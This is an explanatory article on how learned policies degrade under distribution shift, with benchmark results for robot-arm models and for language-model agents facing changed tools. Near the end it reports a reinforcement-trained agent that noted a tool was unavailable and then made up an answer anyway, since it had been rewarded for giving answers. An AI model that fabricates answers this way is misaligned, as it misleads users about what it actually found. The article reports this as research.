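# Graceful degradation of learned policies under distribution shift: what performance guarantees can and cannot promise

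## What does it mean for a learned policy to degrade gracefully?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted to data or experience, rather than one an engineer wrote by hand. Learned policies steer robot arms, drive cars, play games and operate software, and they tend to work best in situations similar to those they were trained on. A policy degrades gracefully if, as situations become less similar, its performance worsens slowly, or visibly, or at least without causing damage. Research on the subject measures how performance declines and tries to prove limits on that decline.

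Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements, using a learned policy that turns camera images into wheel speeds and steering angles. Its makers trained it over one dry summer, and by September it delivers nearly every parcel. Then it starts to rain, and the robot meets wet leaves, puddles and drops on its lens. The policy will still output speeds and angles, but nobody chose what they would be in these conditions, because the training data only covered dry pavement.

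### The robot and its environment

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state (the robot's position and speed, the condition of the pavement, the people nearby). The robot takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step receives a numerical reward, perhaps plus ten for a delivered parcel, with a small deduction for every second and a large one for a collision.

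*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the process as M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and p(s₀) is the probability that an episode starts in state s₀. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A camera shows only part of the state, so the robot's policy works from an observation o, which has probability p(o | s) in state s.

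One complete run of the policy is a rollout, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon. The return is the total reward the policy collects in a rollout. When rollouts have no fixed end, researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each successive one by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, to get r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. The return varies by chance from one rollout to the next, so researchers compare its average, written J(π, M) for policy π in environment M.

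The training distribution is the probability of each situation occurring during training, and its support is the set of situations whose probability was above zero. Distribution shift occurs when the probabilities differ between training and use, as they do when summer turns to autumn. A street that the robot has never seen is not necessarily a shift. If its makers drew the training streets at random from the city's map and the new street comes from the same map, the probabilities have not changed, and the robot only has to generalise. Kirk and colleagues give the example of Procgen, a set of computer games that generate their own levels, where researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels and score it on the full range.

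### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by the part of the process that changes. They illustrate this with a 30-by-30 gridworld containing ten obstacles and one target. The agent sees a small window around its cell and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. They trained three common learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on this board for 250 episodes, then altered one component and continued training for another 150. The table lists their alterations alongside the delivery robot example and gives average success rates for the last 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

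| What changes | Delivery robot | Gridworld, before and after | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Starts from a depot in another district | Start on the bottom side; start on the right side | 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.73 → 0.59 |
| Dynamics | Wheels slip on wet stone | Obstacles stand still; obstacles move one cell per step | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Observation | A knock tilts the camera | True view; view displaced by one cell in both directions | 0.96 → 0.44 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
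| Reward | The operator now cares more about speed | Move, obstacle and target score −0.0001, −10, +10; then −0.1, −1, +1 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper chip rounds the numbers | Exact action scores; rounded action scores | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.81 |

These figures combine the drop in performance with the recovery, because learning continued after the change. PPO was also still improving at episode 250, so its rise from 0.73 to 0.76 under a displaced view does not mean that the displacement helped. Under every alteration, each algorithm did worse on average than it did without one. With only five runs per condition and wide variation among them, small differences are weak evidence. A clearer difference is that moving obstacles were the least harmful of the four environment changes for DQN but the most harmful for PPO.

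Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a policy's robustness to one kind of shift does not establish its robustness to another, and published results that they reanalyse support this. Random noise on the sensors of a simulated running robot reduced its policy's return by 84%, while noise of the same numerical size on its actions reduced it by 34%, though the two disturbances may not be equally severe.

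Unlike other shifts, a reward shift changes only the value of a policy's actions, not the actions themselves, provided the policy has stopped learning and does not observe its reward. Real changes also seldom occur one at a time. Rain, for example, affects both the wheels' grip and the camera's image.

It also matters when a disturbance begins. Rain may start before the robot leaves the depot or when it is halfway down the street. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, separates the two cases by keeping some disturbances fixed for a whole episode and introducing others while the robot is working. It was motivated by the original LIBERO tests' close resemblance to the training data, which makes a high score on them a poor guide to the declines researchers measure when conditions change.

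### Putting a number on the shift

To claim that performance falls slowly as the shift grows, one needs a measure of the shift. A common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events E, of |P(E) − Q(E)|

Suppose a stretch of pavement was dry with probability 0.95 and wet with probability 0.05 during training, but in October the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes, which here is (0.35 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.35. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no situation in common.

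The measure depends on how much probability shifts, regardless of how severe the new conditions are. If the training pavements were all dry, a town with a tenth of its pavement damp is at a distance of 0.1 from them, and so is a town with a tenth of its pavement under black ice. Both are closer to training than October was in the example above, at 0.35, even though October included only conditions the robot had already met and the ice is wholly outside the support of the training distribution. The distance also depends on whether one compares distributions over the weather at departure, the next state after a given action, or whole rollouts, so a claim about "small shifts" means little unless it specifies which.

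### Three meanings of "graceful"

Engineers used the term "graceful degradation" long before machine learning adopted it. A system that degrades gracefully loses function gradually, whereas a brittle one performs acceptably up to some limit and then fails abruptly. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains that in computer networks, graceful degradation means that function shrinks in a controlled manner as machines fail. Some networks do this only until too few machines remain to form a quorum, and then stop working. In cars, according to *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023), it means shutting down less important applications to keep more important ones running. Someone has decided in advance which of the car's applications to shut down first, but a neural network has no such predefined order.

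*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of vision models, defines graceful degradation in machine learning as optimising the drop in a model's performance as its data lie further from the training distribution. Dymond is less concerned with the errors themselves than with how they occur, since models often make wrong predictions on unfamiliar images with great confidence. The survey divides remedies into passive and active ones.

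A passive approach uses only what the model has already learned. For example, a drone surveying a coast after a tsunami might flag an image as outside its competence, or report that land is flooded without naming the type of land underneath. An active approach updates the model with new information, such as labels from an operator, or retrains it for the new conditions.

Dymond studies image classification, where a mistake about one picture usually leaves the next picture unchanged. A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, so the active approach carries a risk that a classifier mostly avoids. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) shifted one of the sensor readings of a simulated four-legged walker, and its policies could no longer walk. None recovered with learning switched off, but two of the three versions came back close to their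 original performance with it on. The versions differed in how often training had hidden parts of the observation. The recovery was real, but it came after a total collapse, and a delivery robot that collapsed this way might be stuck in the road while it relearned to drive.

So the phrase covers at least three properties that can come apart.

One meaning of graceful degradation is that performance falls at most in proportion to the shift. In symbols, J(π, M₀) − J(π, M) ≤ C × d(M₀, M), where J is the performance of policy π in a given environment, M₀ is the training environment, M is the new one, d is a distance between them, and C is a constant. The bound is useful only if C is small enough. If performance is a success rate between 0 and 1 and C is 20, a shift of 0.05 allows the rate to fall from 1 to 0. The bound is then vacuous, because a success rate can't fall by more than 1 anyway.

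Degrading gracefully can also mean failing in a way that somebody or something notices in time to act. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which this is hard. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent observes "left" with probability 0.7 both times, so a monitor that checks only the starting observations detects no change, even though both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed. A monitor can detect the error only once the agent moves.

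The last is failure that does no harm, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the policy. For example, a robot that halts is only a nuisance on a wide pavement but is dangerous on a tram crossing.

Three hypothetical robots illustrate how these differ. The table sketches their degradation curves, giving the share of parcels delivered as more of the route becomes wet.

| Wet share of the route | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
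|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 98% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| Robot B | 98% | 97% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Robot C | 98% | 97% | 35% | 5% | 0% |

A policy's degradation can be proportional to the shift, noticed by its operator, or harmless, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Consider three delivery robots on wet pavement. Robot A degrades proportionally, losing eight points from its score for every extra quarter of the pavement that is wet, but when it fails, it slides off the kerb into traffic without sending an alarm. Robot B is brittle, but its failure is noticed because it alerts its operator the moment its wheels lose their grip. It is too heavy to stop, so it also ends up in the road. Robot C is equally brittle, but it is light and slow, and its failure is harmless. It gets stuck against a hedge with the parcel dry inside and keeps reporting that it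 is under way.

B and C have identical curves because the plot shows only completed deliveries, not alarms or accidents. A plot of return would distinguish them only if the reward penalized accidents.

A flat performance curve can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues note that a model performing no better than chance in both training and testing has no gap between the two. Similarly, a robot that never leaves the depot performs no worse in the rain and harms nobody. A claim of graceful degradation therefore has to state the starting level of performance as well as the decline.

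### The form of a guarantee

A measured curve covers the conditions that somebody tried. A guarantee reaches further, to every environment of a stated kind, and most guarantees in this field fit one template:

For every environment M in the set U, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most ε.

For the delivery robot, the guarantee might be that on every pavement with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8, with probability at least 95%, the share of parcels delivered falls by no more than five percentage points. U is the uncertainty set, δ is the permitted chance of being wrong, and ε is the permitted loss.

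A guarantee must specify what its probability refers to and what its loss is measured against. A figure of 95% may be the chance that the sample of trial runs did not mislead the engineers, or the share of rollouts that go well. An operator who confuses the two will expect the wrong thing. Measuring loss against the robot's own dry-weather record counts the weather's effect against the policy, since even the best possible driver would deliver fewer parcels on sheet ice. Loss measured against the best policy for the new conditions, or against an expert, is called regret. It is fairer but harder to compute, because it requires knowing how well that policy or expert would have done.

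The loss can also count things other than lost parcels. If it counts collisions, the template describes harmlessness, and if it counts failures that raise no alarm, the template describes noticing. If ε grows with distance from the training distribution, the template describes proportional loss.

The guarantee applies only within U. A guarantee for pavements with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.8 remains true when the policy meets black ice with a coefficient of 0.1, but it doesn't bound the policy's performance there. In that sense the guarantee is brittle, even if the policy's actual performance declines gradually.

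Work on distributed algorithms offers a way to soften this edge. *Gracefully Degrading Gathering in Dynamic Rings* (2018), which studies robots that must meet while the paths between them appear and disappear, calls an algorithm gracefully degrading if it solves the full problem under strong assumptions and weaker versions of it under weaker assumptions. The delivery robot could similarly have guarantees that weaken as grip falls. Above one level of grip, parcels would arrive on time. Above a lower level, they might be late, but the robot would still avoid collisions. Below that, the only guarantee would be a safe stop.

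Such a ladder is easy to write down. The remaining questions are about which of its values anyone can determine for a real learned policy: how wide U can be before ε is as large as the whole return, what evidence supports δ, and how an operator could tell whether this morning's pavement is still in U.

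## How does the performance of robot policies fall as conditions change?

The most detailed measurements of decline come from robot arms that move objects around a table. Many of these arms now run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and usually readings of the arm's position into motor commands. Developers typically start from a model that has already learned to connect pictures with text, then train it to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. A command moves the hand a small distance, turns it slightly, and opens or closes the gripper. The model usually produces a short batch of commands, which the arm carries out before the model receives new images.

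LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks published in 2023, is a common test for these models. Researchers mostly use 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten. In one suite, the arm must pick up a particular black bowl, such as the one next to the ramekin, and in another it must put various groceries in a basket. In the third, the goals range from opening a drawer to turning on a stove. The last has longer tasks, such as turning on the stove and then putting a moka pot on it. A program checks whether everything ended up as it should and marks each rollout as a success or a failure. Models train on demonstrations of these same tasks, and the best succeed in more than 95% of rollouts.

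### Changing one thing at a time

To find weaknesses that don't show up in such scores, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran ten models on the LIBERO tasks with one thing changed at a time. They moved the camera that overlooks the table, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, changed the textures of the walls and table, added noise to the images, or rearranged the objects. The final benchmark contains 10,030 of these variants.

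The study reports that success fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera or starting pose. This describes some of the models well. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 94.2% of standard rollouts but in only 13.8% with a moved camera and 6.0% from a new starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of an open model, fell less, from 97.1% to 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% from a new starting pose. Whether the changes were modest is debatable, since some turned the camera by only 2 degrees but others doubled its distance from the table or swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene.

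Changes in lighting and textures lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate much less, to 88.7% and 93.3% respectively. A second camera on the arm's wrist explains part of this. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the overhead view and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. With both views black, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera moves with the hand and views objects up close, so a change in the room's light alters its image less. It also helps when the overhead camera moves. Under camera changes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera had a success rate of only 10.4%.

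Adding objects to the table barely affected several of the models, but moving the target object sharply reduced their success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually stands.

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To test whether the models understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. It did about as well as before on the grocery suite and clearly worse only on the long tasks. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm often still reached for the soup. The model therefore tolerated new wording mostly because it ignored the instruction. A policy can do this and still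 succeed on the standard tasks because the scene is enough to determine what to do.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes preserve 80% and 70% of successes separately and their effects are independent, together they should preserve the product, 56%. The pairs consistently preserved less than the product for their two changes. Results on single changes will therefore tend to overstate how well a policy copes with something like rain, which changes several conditions at once.

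### What later models improved

Several groups have since run newer models on the same variants. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called ABot-M0 on the standard tasks and tested it on all 10,030 variants without further training. The model succeeded in 96.75% of rollouts on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the variants. Its success rate on the variants ranged from 60.77% for new starting poses to 94.92% for changed lighting, and was 65.67% for moved cameras.

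Other groups changed the design of the policy. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last part of the network, which outputs the commands. Most VLAs express a movement in fixed room coordinates, so pulling open a drawer is a different command for every direction the drawer faces. The paper's model, MCF-Proto, first predicts axes rotated to suit the movement, then expresses the command in them. *ΔWAM* (2026) trains a policy to predict both what to do and how the camera image will change, and penalises errors more heavily in the parts of the image prediction that depend on the robot's action. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces w²VLA, which processes the object's location separately from the skill to perform on it.

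The table gives success rates in percent on the standard tasks and under four of the seven changes.

| Model | Figures from | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| ABot-M0 | Ma and colleagues | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
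| MCF-Proto | Yang and colleagues | 97.7 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 82.1 |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |
| w²VLA | Tsagkas and colleagues | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 67.3 |

Models have improved the most at handling changes in starting pose. This was the worst or second-worst change for most of the 2025 models, and ΔWAM has nearly closed the gap. But ΔWAM does worse than π0 when objects move, and no better than several older models when the camera moves. Its paper reports a total of 87.8% over all variants, the best of any model it lists, but that total doesn't follow from the paper's own results for the seven changes. Those results average about 83% when weighted by the number of variants of each kind in RoboSeed. The same calculation for π0.5 reproduces its published 85.7%, so on these figures π0.5 is still ahead overall.

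w²VLA shows how uneven a policy's robustness can be. Rewording, lighting, textures and image noise each cost it less than two points, and a moved camera cost it 78.8. Tsagkas and colleagues trace the collapse to the design. The policy receives the target's position as a location in the image and learns which hand movement goes with each location. Once the camera moves, the same location corresponds to a different place on the table, so the arm reaches confidently for the wrong spot. The model even had help in this test, because the simulator supplied the objects' outlines in the image.

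Camera changes remain hard for nearly every model. The exception is one that Fei and colleagues trained further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes, which raised its success rate under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so much of the gain probably came from making the new camera positions familiar. Even after this wider training, the model succeeded only 30.3% of the time when starting poses changed.

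Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because results for the same model can vary greatly between evaluations. *ΔWAM* lists π0's success rate under camera changes as 13.8% in the published results and 61.0% in a rerun.

### Degradation curves

An average over many variants shows how much performance a policy loses, but drawing a degradation curve requires testing the policy as one change increases in size. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at mild, medium and strong settings. The disturbances included changes to the scene and the images, false readings of the arm's position, and delays before the arm carried out a command. Each point on a curve comes from 200 rollouts, with five random seeds for each of the 40 standard tasks. The table shows some of the results, in percent. GR00T-N1.7 is a model from NVIDIA,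 and TBD-VLA is a research model that generates its commands in blocks.

| Model and disturbance | Settings | None | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7, camera shifted | Up to 5° and 1 cm; 10° and 3 cm; 15° and 5 cm | 95 | 63 | 46 | 29 |
| GR00T-N1.7, objects added | 1; 3; 5 | 95 | 72 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| π0.5, motion blur | 5; 9; 15 pixels | 97 | 65 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 5; 9; 15 pixels | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
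| OpenVLA-OFT, irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 1; 2; 3 | 92.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The shape of the decline depends on both the disturbance and the policy. GR00T-N1.7's success rate falls almost linearly as the camera shifts further, losing about 17 points at each step after the first. This is steep, but close to graceful degradation in the proportional sense. Blur reduces π0.5's success rate from 65% to almost zero, while TBD-VLA's stays flat over the same range. A single irrelevant clause, the mildest setting of that disturbance, reduces OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%. Standard scores don't predict these differences. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeed in 95% of undisturbed rollouts, but they average 57.4% and 49.7% over all disturbances.

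The first drop in these curves may overstate the effect of the disturbances. π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to between 60.5% and 76% under each of the 22 disturbances at the mildest setting. Some of those settings are barely visible, such as image compression at 90% quality or a slight change in brightness. On LIBERO-Plus, changes in lighting barely lowered the same model's success rate. Chen and colleagues do not explain the loss. It was similar across very different disturbances, which suggests that something else about the disturbed runs lowered success, though nobody has shown this. The slope from mild to strong is therefore better evidence of the disturbances' effect than the drop from undisturbed to mild.

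### Why success can rise with severity

GR00T-N1.7 did better with five extra objects on the table than with one. Under the same change, π0.5 rose from 75.5% to 93% and TBD-VLA from 78.5% to 88%. Four of the seven models improved at both steps. Chance could account for part of these gains, since it can easily produce differences of several percentage points with 200 rollouts per point, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

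The settings measure how much the testers changed the scene, which need not match how hard the task became. The benchmark places the extra objects where they touch nothing, so five may obstruct the arm no more than one does. Chen and colleagues add that a disturbance can help by accident, or lead the arm into situations it happens to handle better. They suggest comparing individual rollouts to find out which occurred, but have not yet settled the question.

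For some disturbances, the three settings differ in kind as well as severity. When position readings go missing, the mild setting repeats the previous reading a tenth of the time, but the strong one replaces every reading with zero. GR00T-N1.7 did slightly better under the strong setting (64.5%) than under the mild one (59.5%), possibly because a permanent zero is easier to ignore than an occasional stale reading. TBD-VLA, which evidently depends on those readings, fell from 68% under the mild setting to 0.5% under the strong one.

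### Why there is no single scale

Degrees of camera rotation, pixels of blur and the number of irrelevant clauses in an instruction have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a 10-degree camera turn is a larger shift than three extra objects. Total variation distance does not help because it ignores severity. The standard LIBERO demonstrations use a fixed camera position, so turning the camera by one degree produces the same maximum distance of 1 as turning it by fifteen.

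A shift can also be measured by its effect on success, but then success falls with larger shifts by construction. Fei and colleagues, for example, sorted their variants into five difficulty levels by how often four models succeeded on them. The drop in those models' success from level to level is therefore little evidence of how they respond to larger changes in the world. The order of the levels may also be wrong for a fifth model. Of the seven kinds of change, camera changes are the hardest for w²VLA, but ΔWAM handles them slightly better than a new layout.

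A single factor, such as camera position, can include several kinds of change. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera that overlooks the table. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, also moved the wrist camera and found that policies were far more sensitive to that change. So although the wrist camera protects a policy from changes elsewhere in the scene, it is itself a weak point. The same label can also mean different things in different benchmarks. Layout changes reduced ΔWAM's success to 58.4% on LIBERO-Plus. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a set of two-armed tasks with the same seven categories, a version of the policy trained for those tasks succeeded 91.3% of the time under layout changes, compared with 92.2% when undisturbed.

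Each curve therefore tells us only about one policy under one well-specified change. Guaranteeing that performance falls by at most some constant times the shift would require a distance that reflects both the policy and the change, and none of these benchmarks provides one.

### Evidence from real robots

All the figures so far come from simulation. Several recent studies on real robots also vary one factor at a time, so that a drop in success has an identifiable cause. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes six such tests, including moving the object by about 10 cm, covering the table with a cloth, and driving the arm to another pose before it starts. *GuidedVLA* (2026) resets the scene before every trial and then applies one kind of change, and *WISE* (2026) varies the working height, the lighting, the surrounding objects and the wording separately. The details differ. To change the lighting, RoboSnap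 turns off the room light, GuidedVLA adds coloured lamps, and WISE switches off the workstation's own lamp.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests the effect of camera position on a real arm with three tasks, including closing a laptop and lifting headphones off a stand. Policies from two training methods performed almost equally at the camera positions used in training, with 80 and 79 successes in 90 rollouts each, and differed only at three new positions. This matches the simulated results, in which standard scores also fail to predict robustness.

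Other real-robot trials agree less well with the LIBERO results. In *ΔWAM*'s tests on a two-armed robot, π0.5 scored 0.73 out of 1 for progress on a task of moving cooking ingredients, but 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light. Changes in lighting had hardly affected π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, although they cut its success on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus from 78.4% to 49.6%. The comparison with the real robot isn't exact, because the robot's version of π0.5 had trained on different data and each of its scores averages only three trials. Tsagkas and colleagues placed three to five unfamiliar objects around w²VLA's targets. The share of rollouts in which the arm properly engaged the target fell from 100% to 66.7%, often because the gripper closed on air. Extra objects had been among the mildest disturbances in LIBERO-MOR.

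Real trials are slow, so researchers run few of them and have reason to look for shortcuts, such as predicting the decline from edited images. They typically run ten rollouts per task and condition. If eight succeed, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so ten rollouts would reveal only a severe decline. By contrast, Ma and colleagues ran each of the 10,030 simulated variants once, which gives a precise average for each kind of change but cannot show whether the policy would succeed again on a given variant.

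The averages also depend on what the testers chose to include. LIBERO-MOR gives its 22 disturbances equal weight, and ten affect the images while only two change the scene or the objects' physics. A factory with good lighting and a slow network would need different weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and publish results for each disturbance so readers can weight them for their own conditions.

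Almost all of these studies score only whether the task succeeded, so their curves, like those for the delivery robots, don't show whether the failures were noticed or harmless. They also don't show when a failure began. A small early miss can leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where further errors build up.

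## How well do language-model agents cope with unfamiliar tasks and tools?

Testers who move a robot's camera know where it stood in the demonstrations, so they can say exactly what has changed. This is much harder with agents built on large language models. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the commands it writes, such as a web search. The software adds each result to the text, and the model then writes its next command. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the command.

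The developers of leading language models mostly do not disclose what text the models learned from, so outsiders can't tell whether a given task lies within the support of the training distribution, or how far outside it. Researchers work around this by training an existing model further in one environment, then testing it in others. This method measures distance only from the extra training, whose contents are known exactly. An environment that is new relative to that training may still appear in the text the model first learned from.

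### Training in one environment and testing in four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement fine-tuning to two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). In this method, the agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices from its better attempts more likely. The five text environments were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from the game Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world). The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100.

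| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
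| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Across both sizes, eight of the ten agents improved on average in environments they had not trained in. The gains were small, about 3 points compared with about 46 in the training environment. But in 12 of the 40 pairings of an agent with an unfamiliar environment, the agent scored lower than the same model without the extra training. Training the 7B model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 18 points, probably because both involve searching, but lowered its AlfWorld score by 10.

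The 7B agent trained on BabyAI did worst, losing 3.23 points on average. The loss came from WebShop, where its score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, while its scores in the other three unfamiliar environments rose by 1.8 points on average. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on these lists and could not choose valid actions elsewhere. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B agent trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Each score averages eight attempts per task, which reduces random variation from the attempts but not from the training run.

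Agents had much less trouble with harder tasks in a familiar environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The interface seems to matter more than the difficulty. Transfer was poorest to AlfWorld and SearchQA, which accept only valid commands and give little feedback. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command.

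These results don't provide a degradation curve. The WebShop agent scored 86.5 in WebShop and 24.1 in AlfWorld, but part of that gap exists because AlfWorld was already harder for the model before the extra training. Comparing each agent with the original model removes this problem, but shows only whether the extra training helped or harmed. The environments, like the robots' disturbances, also have no common scale of distance.

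Training in a second environment usually added the new skill without erasing the first. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft and still scored 86.3 on WebShop. But training on BabyAI was still harmful. Adding it after TextCraft reduced the agent's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

### Changing the tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world and altered one part at a time to find out which changes cause agents trouble. The world contains a database of places in Beijing, with names and phone numbers replaced by random strings so that a model cannot answer from memory. The agent has 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's coordinates from its name and one that finds its phone number from its coordinates. Most questions require several tool calls in the right order.

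Lv and colleagues trained two agents from the 7B Qwen2.5 model, one by supervised fine-tuning (copying recorded solutions) and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward mainly for correct final answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly at the end of training. For tests that altered one tool at a time, it gives the average for three tools.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
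|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Results arrive in a different format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the question | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| A random code replaces the tool's name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| The tool keeps its name but has a new function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| The tool reports that it is obsolete and names a substitute | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| The tool returns nothing, though a substitute exists | 55.2 | 62.5 |
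| The subject changes from places to medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| The tools depend on each other in reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The supervised agent relied heavily on the tools' names. It often called a familiar tool for its old use even when the tool's description now ruled that use out, and it tended to ignore what the tools returned. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly each agent abandoned an obsolete tool as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of failed calls, so an agent that switches after one failure scores 1. The original model averaged 0.90 over the three tools, the reinforcement agent 0.99 and the supervised agent 0.21. Supervised training had therefore removed an ability the model already had. Lv and colleagues suspect this happened because the recorded solutions were all successful, so the agent never saw a result that should have changed its plan.

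The agent trained with reinforcement learning was more adaptable than the supervised agent, but irrelevant text around the question lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the supervised agent. Neither agent coped with reversed dependencies. For example, an agent might learn in training to use a place's name to find its coordinates, and the coordinates to find its phone number, but have to find the phone number first in the test. The tools' descriptions stated the new order, but both agents often followed the old one, and each agent's accuracy fell by more than half.

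The agents also failed differently when a question could not be answered. If a necessary tool broke and had no substitute, the supervised agent tended to answer as though the error message were a normal result. The reinforcement agent typically wrote that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Every training question had been solvable and the agent was rewarded for answers, so it had learned to give one even when it had no basis for it. Someone who read its full output, and not just the answer, could at least have spotted the problem.

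Lv and colleagues reduced these failures by adding unexpected results, unsolvable tasks and renamed tools to 30% of the supervised agent's training examples. The agent then declined 99.6% of unsolvable tasks, up from 0.2%. Training with unexpected results alone did little to help the agent recognise unsolvable tasks, raising the figure only to 1.7%, whereas training with unsolvable tasks alone raised it to 99.2%.

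A broader approach is to teach a model how environments respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what an agent would see after each command, such as the next lines in a terminal. The training covered seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. The team reports that agents did better on seven benchmarks when they first received this training. This is positive transfer, because practice at predicting results improved the choice of actions. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, since several of the benchmarks involve terminals, software or search, which the training had covered.

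*Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites a proof that any agent able to generalise across a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its world. This doesn't imply that an agent with such a model will generalise.

### Does step-by-step reasoning carry over?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. If the steps reflect a general method, they should help with problems unlike those in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that the steps mostly reproduce patterns from the training data.

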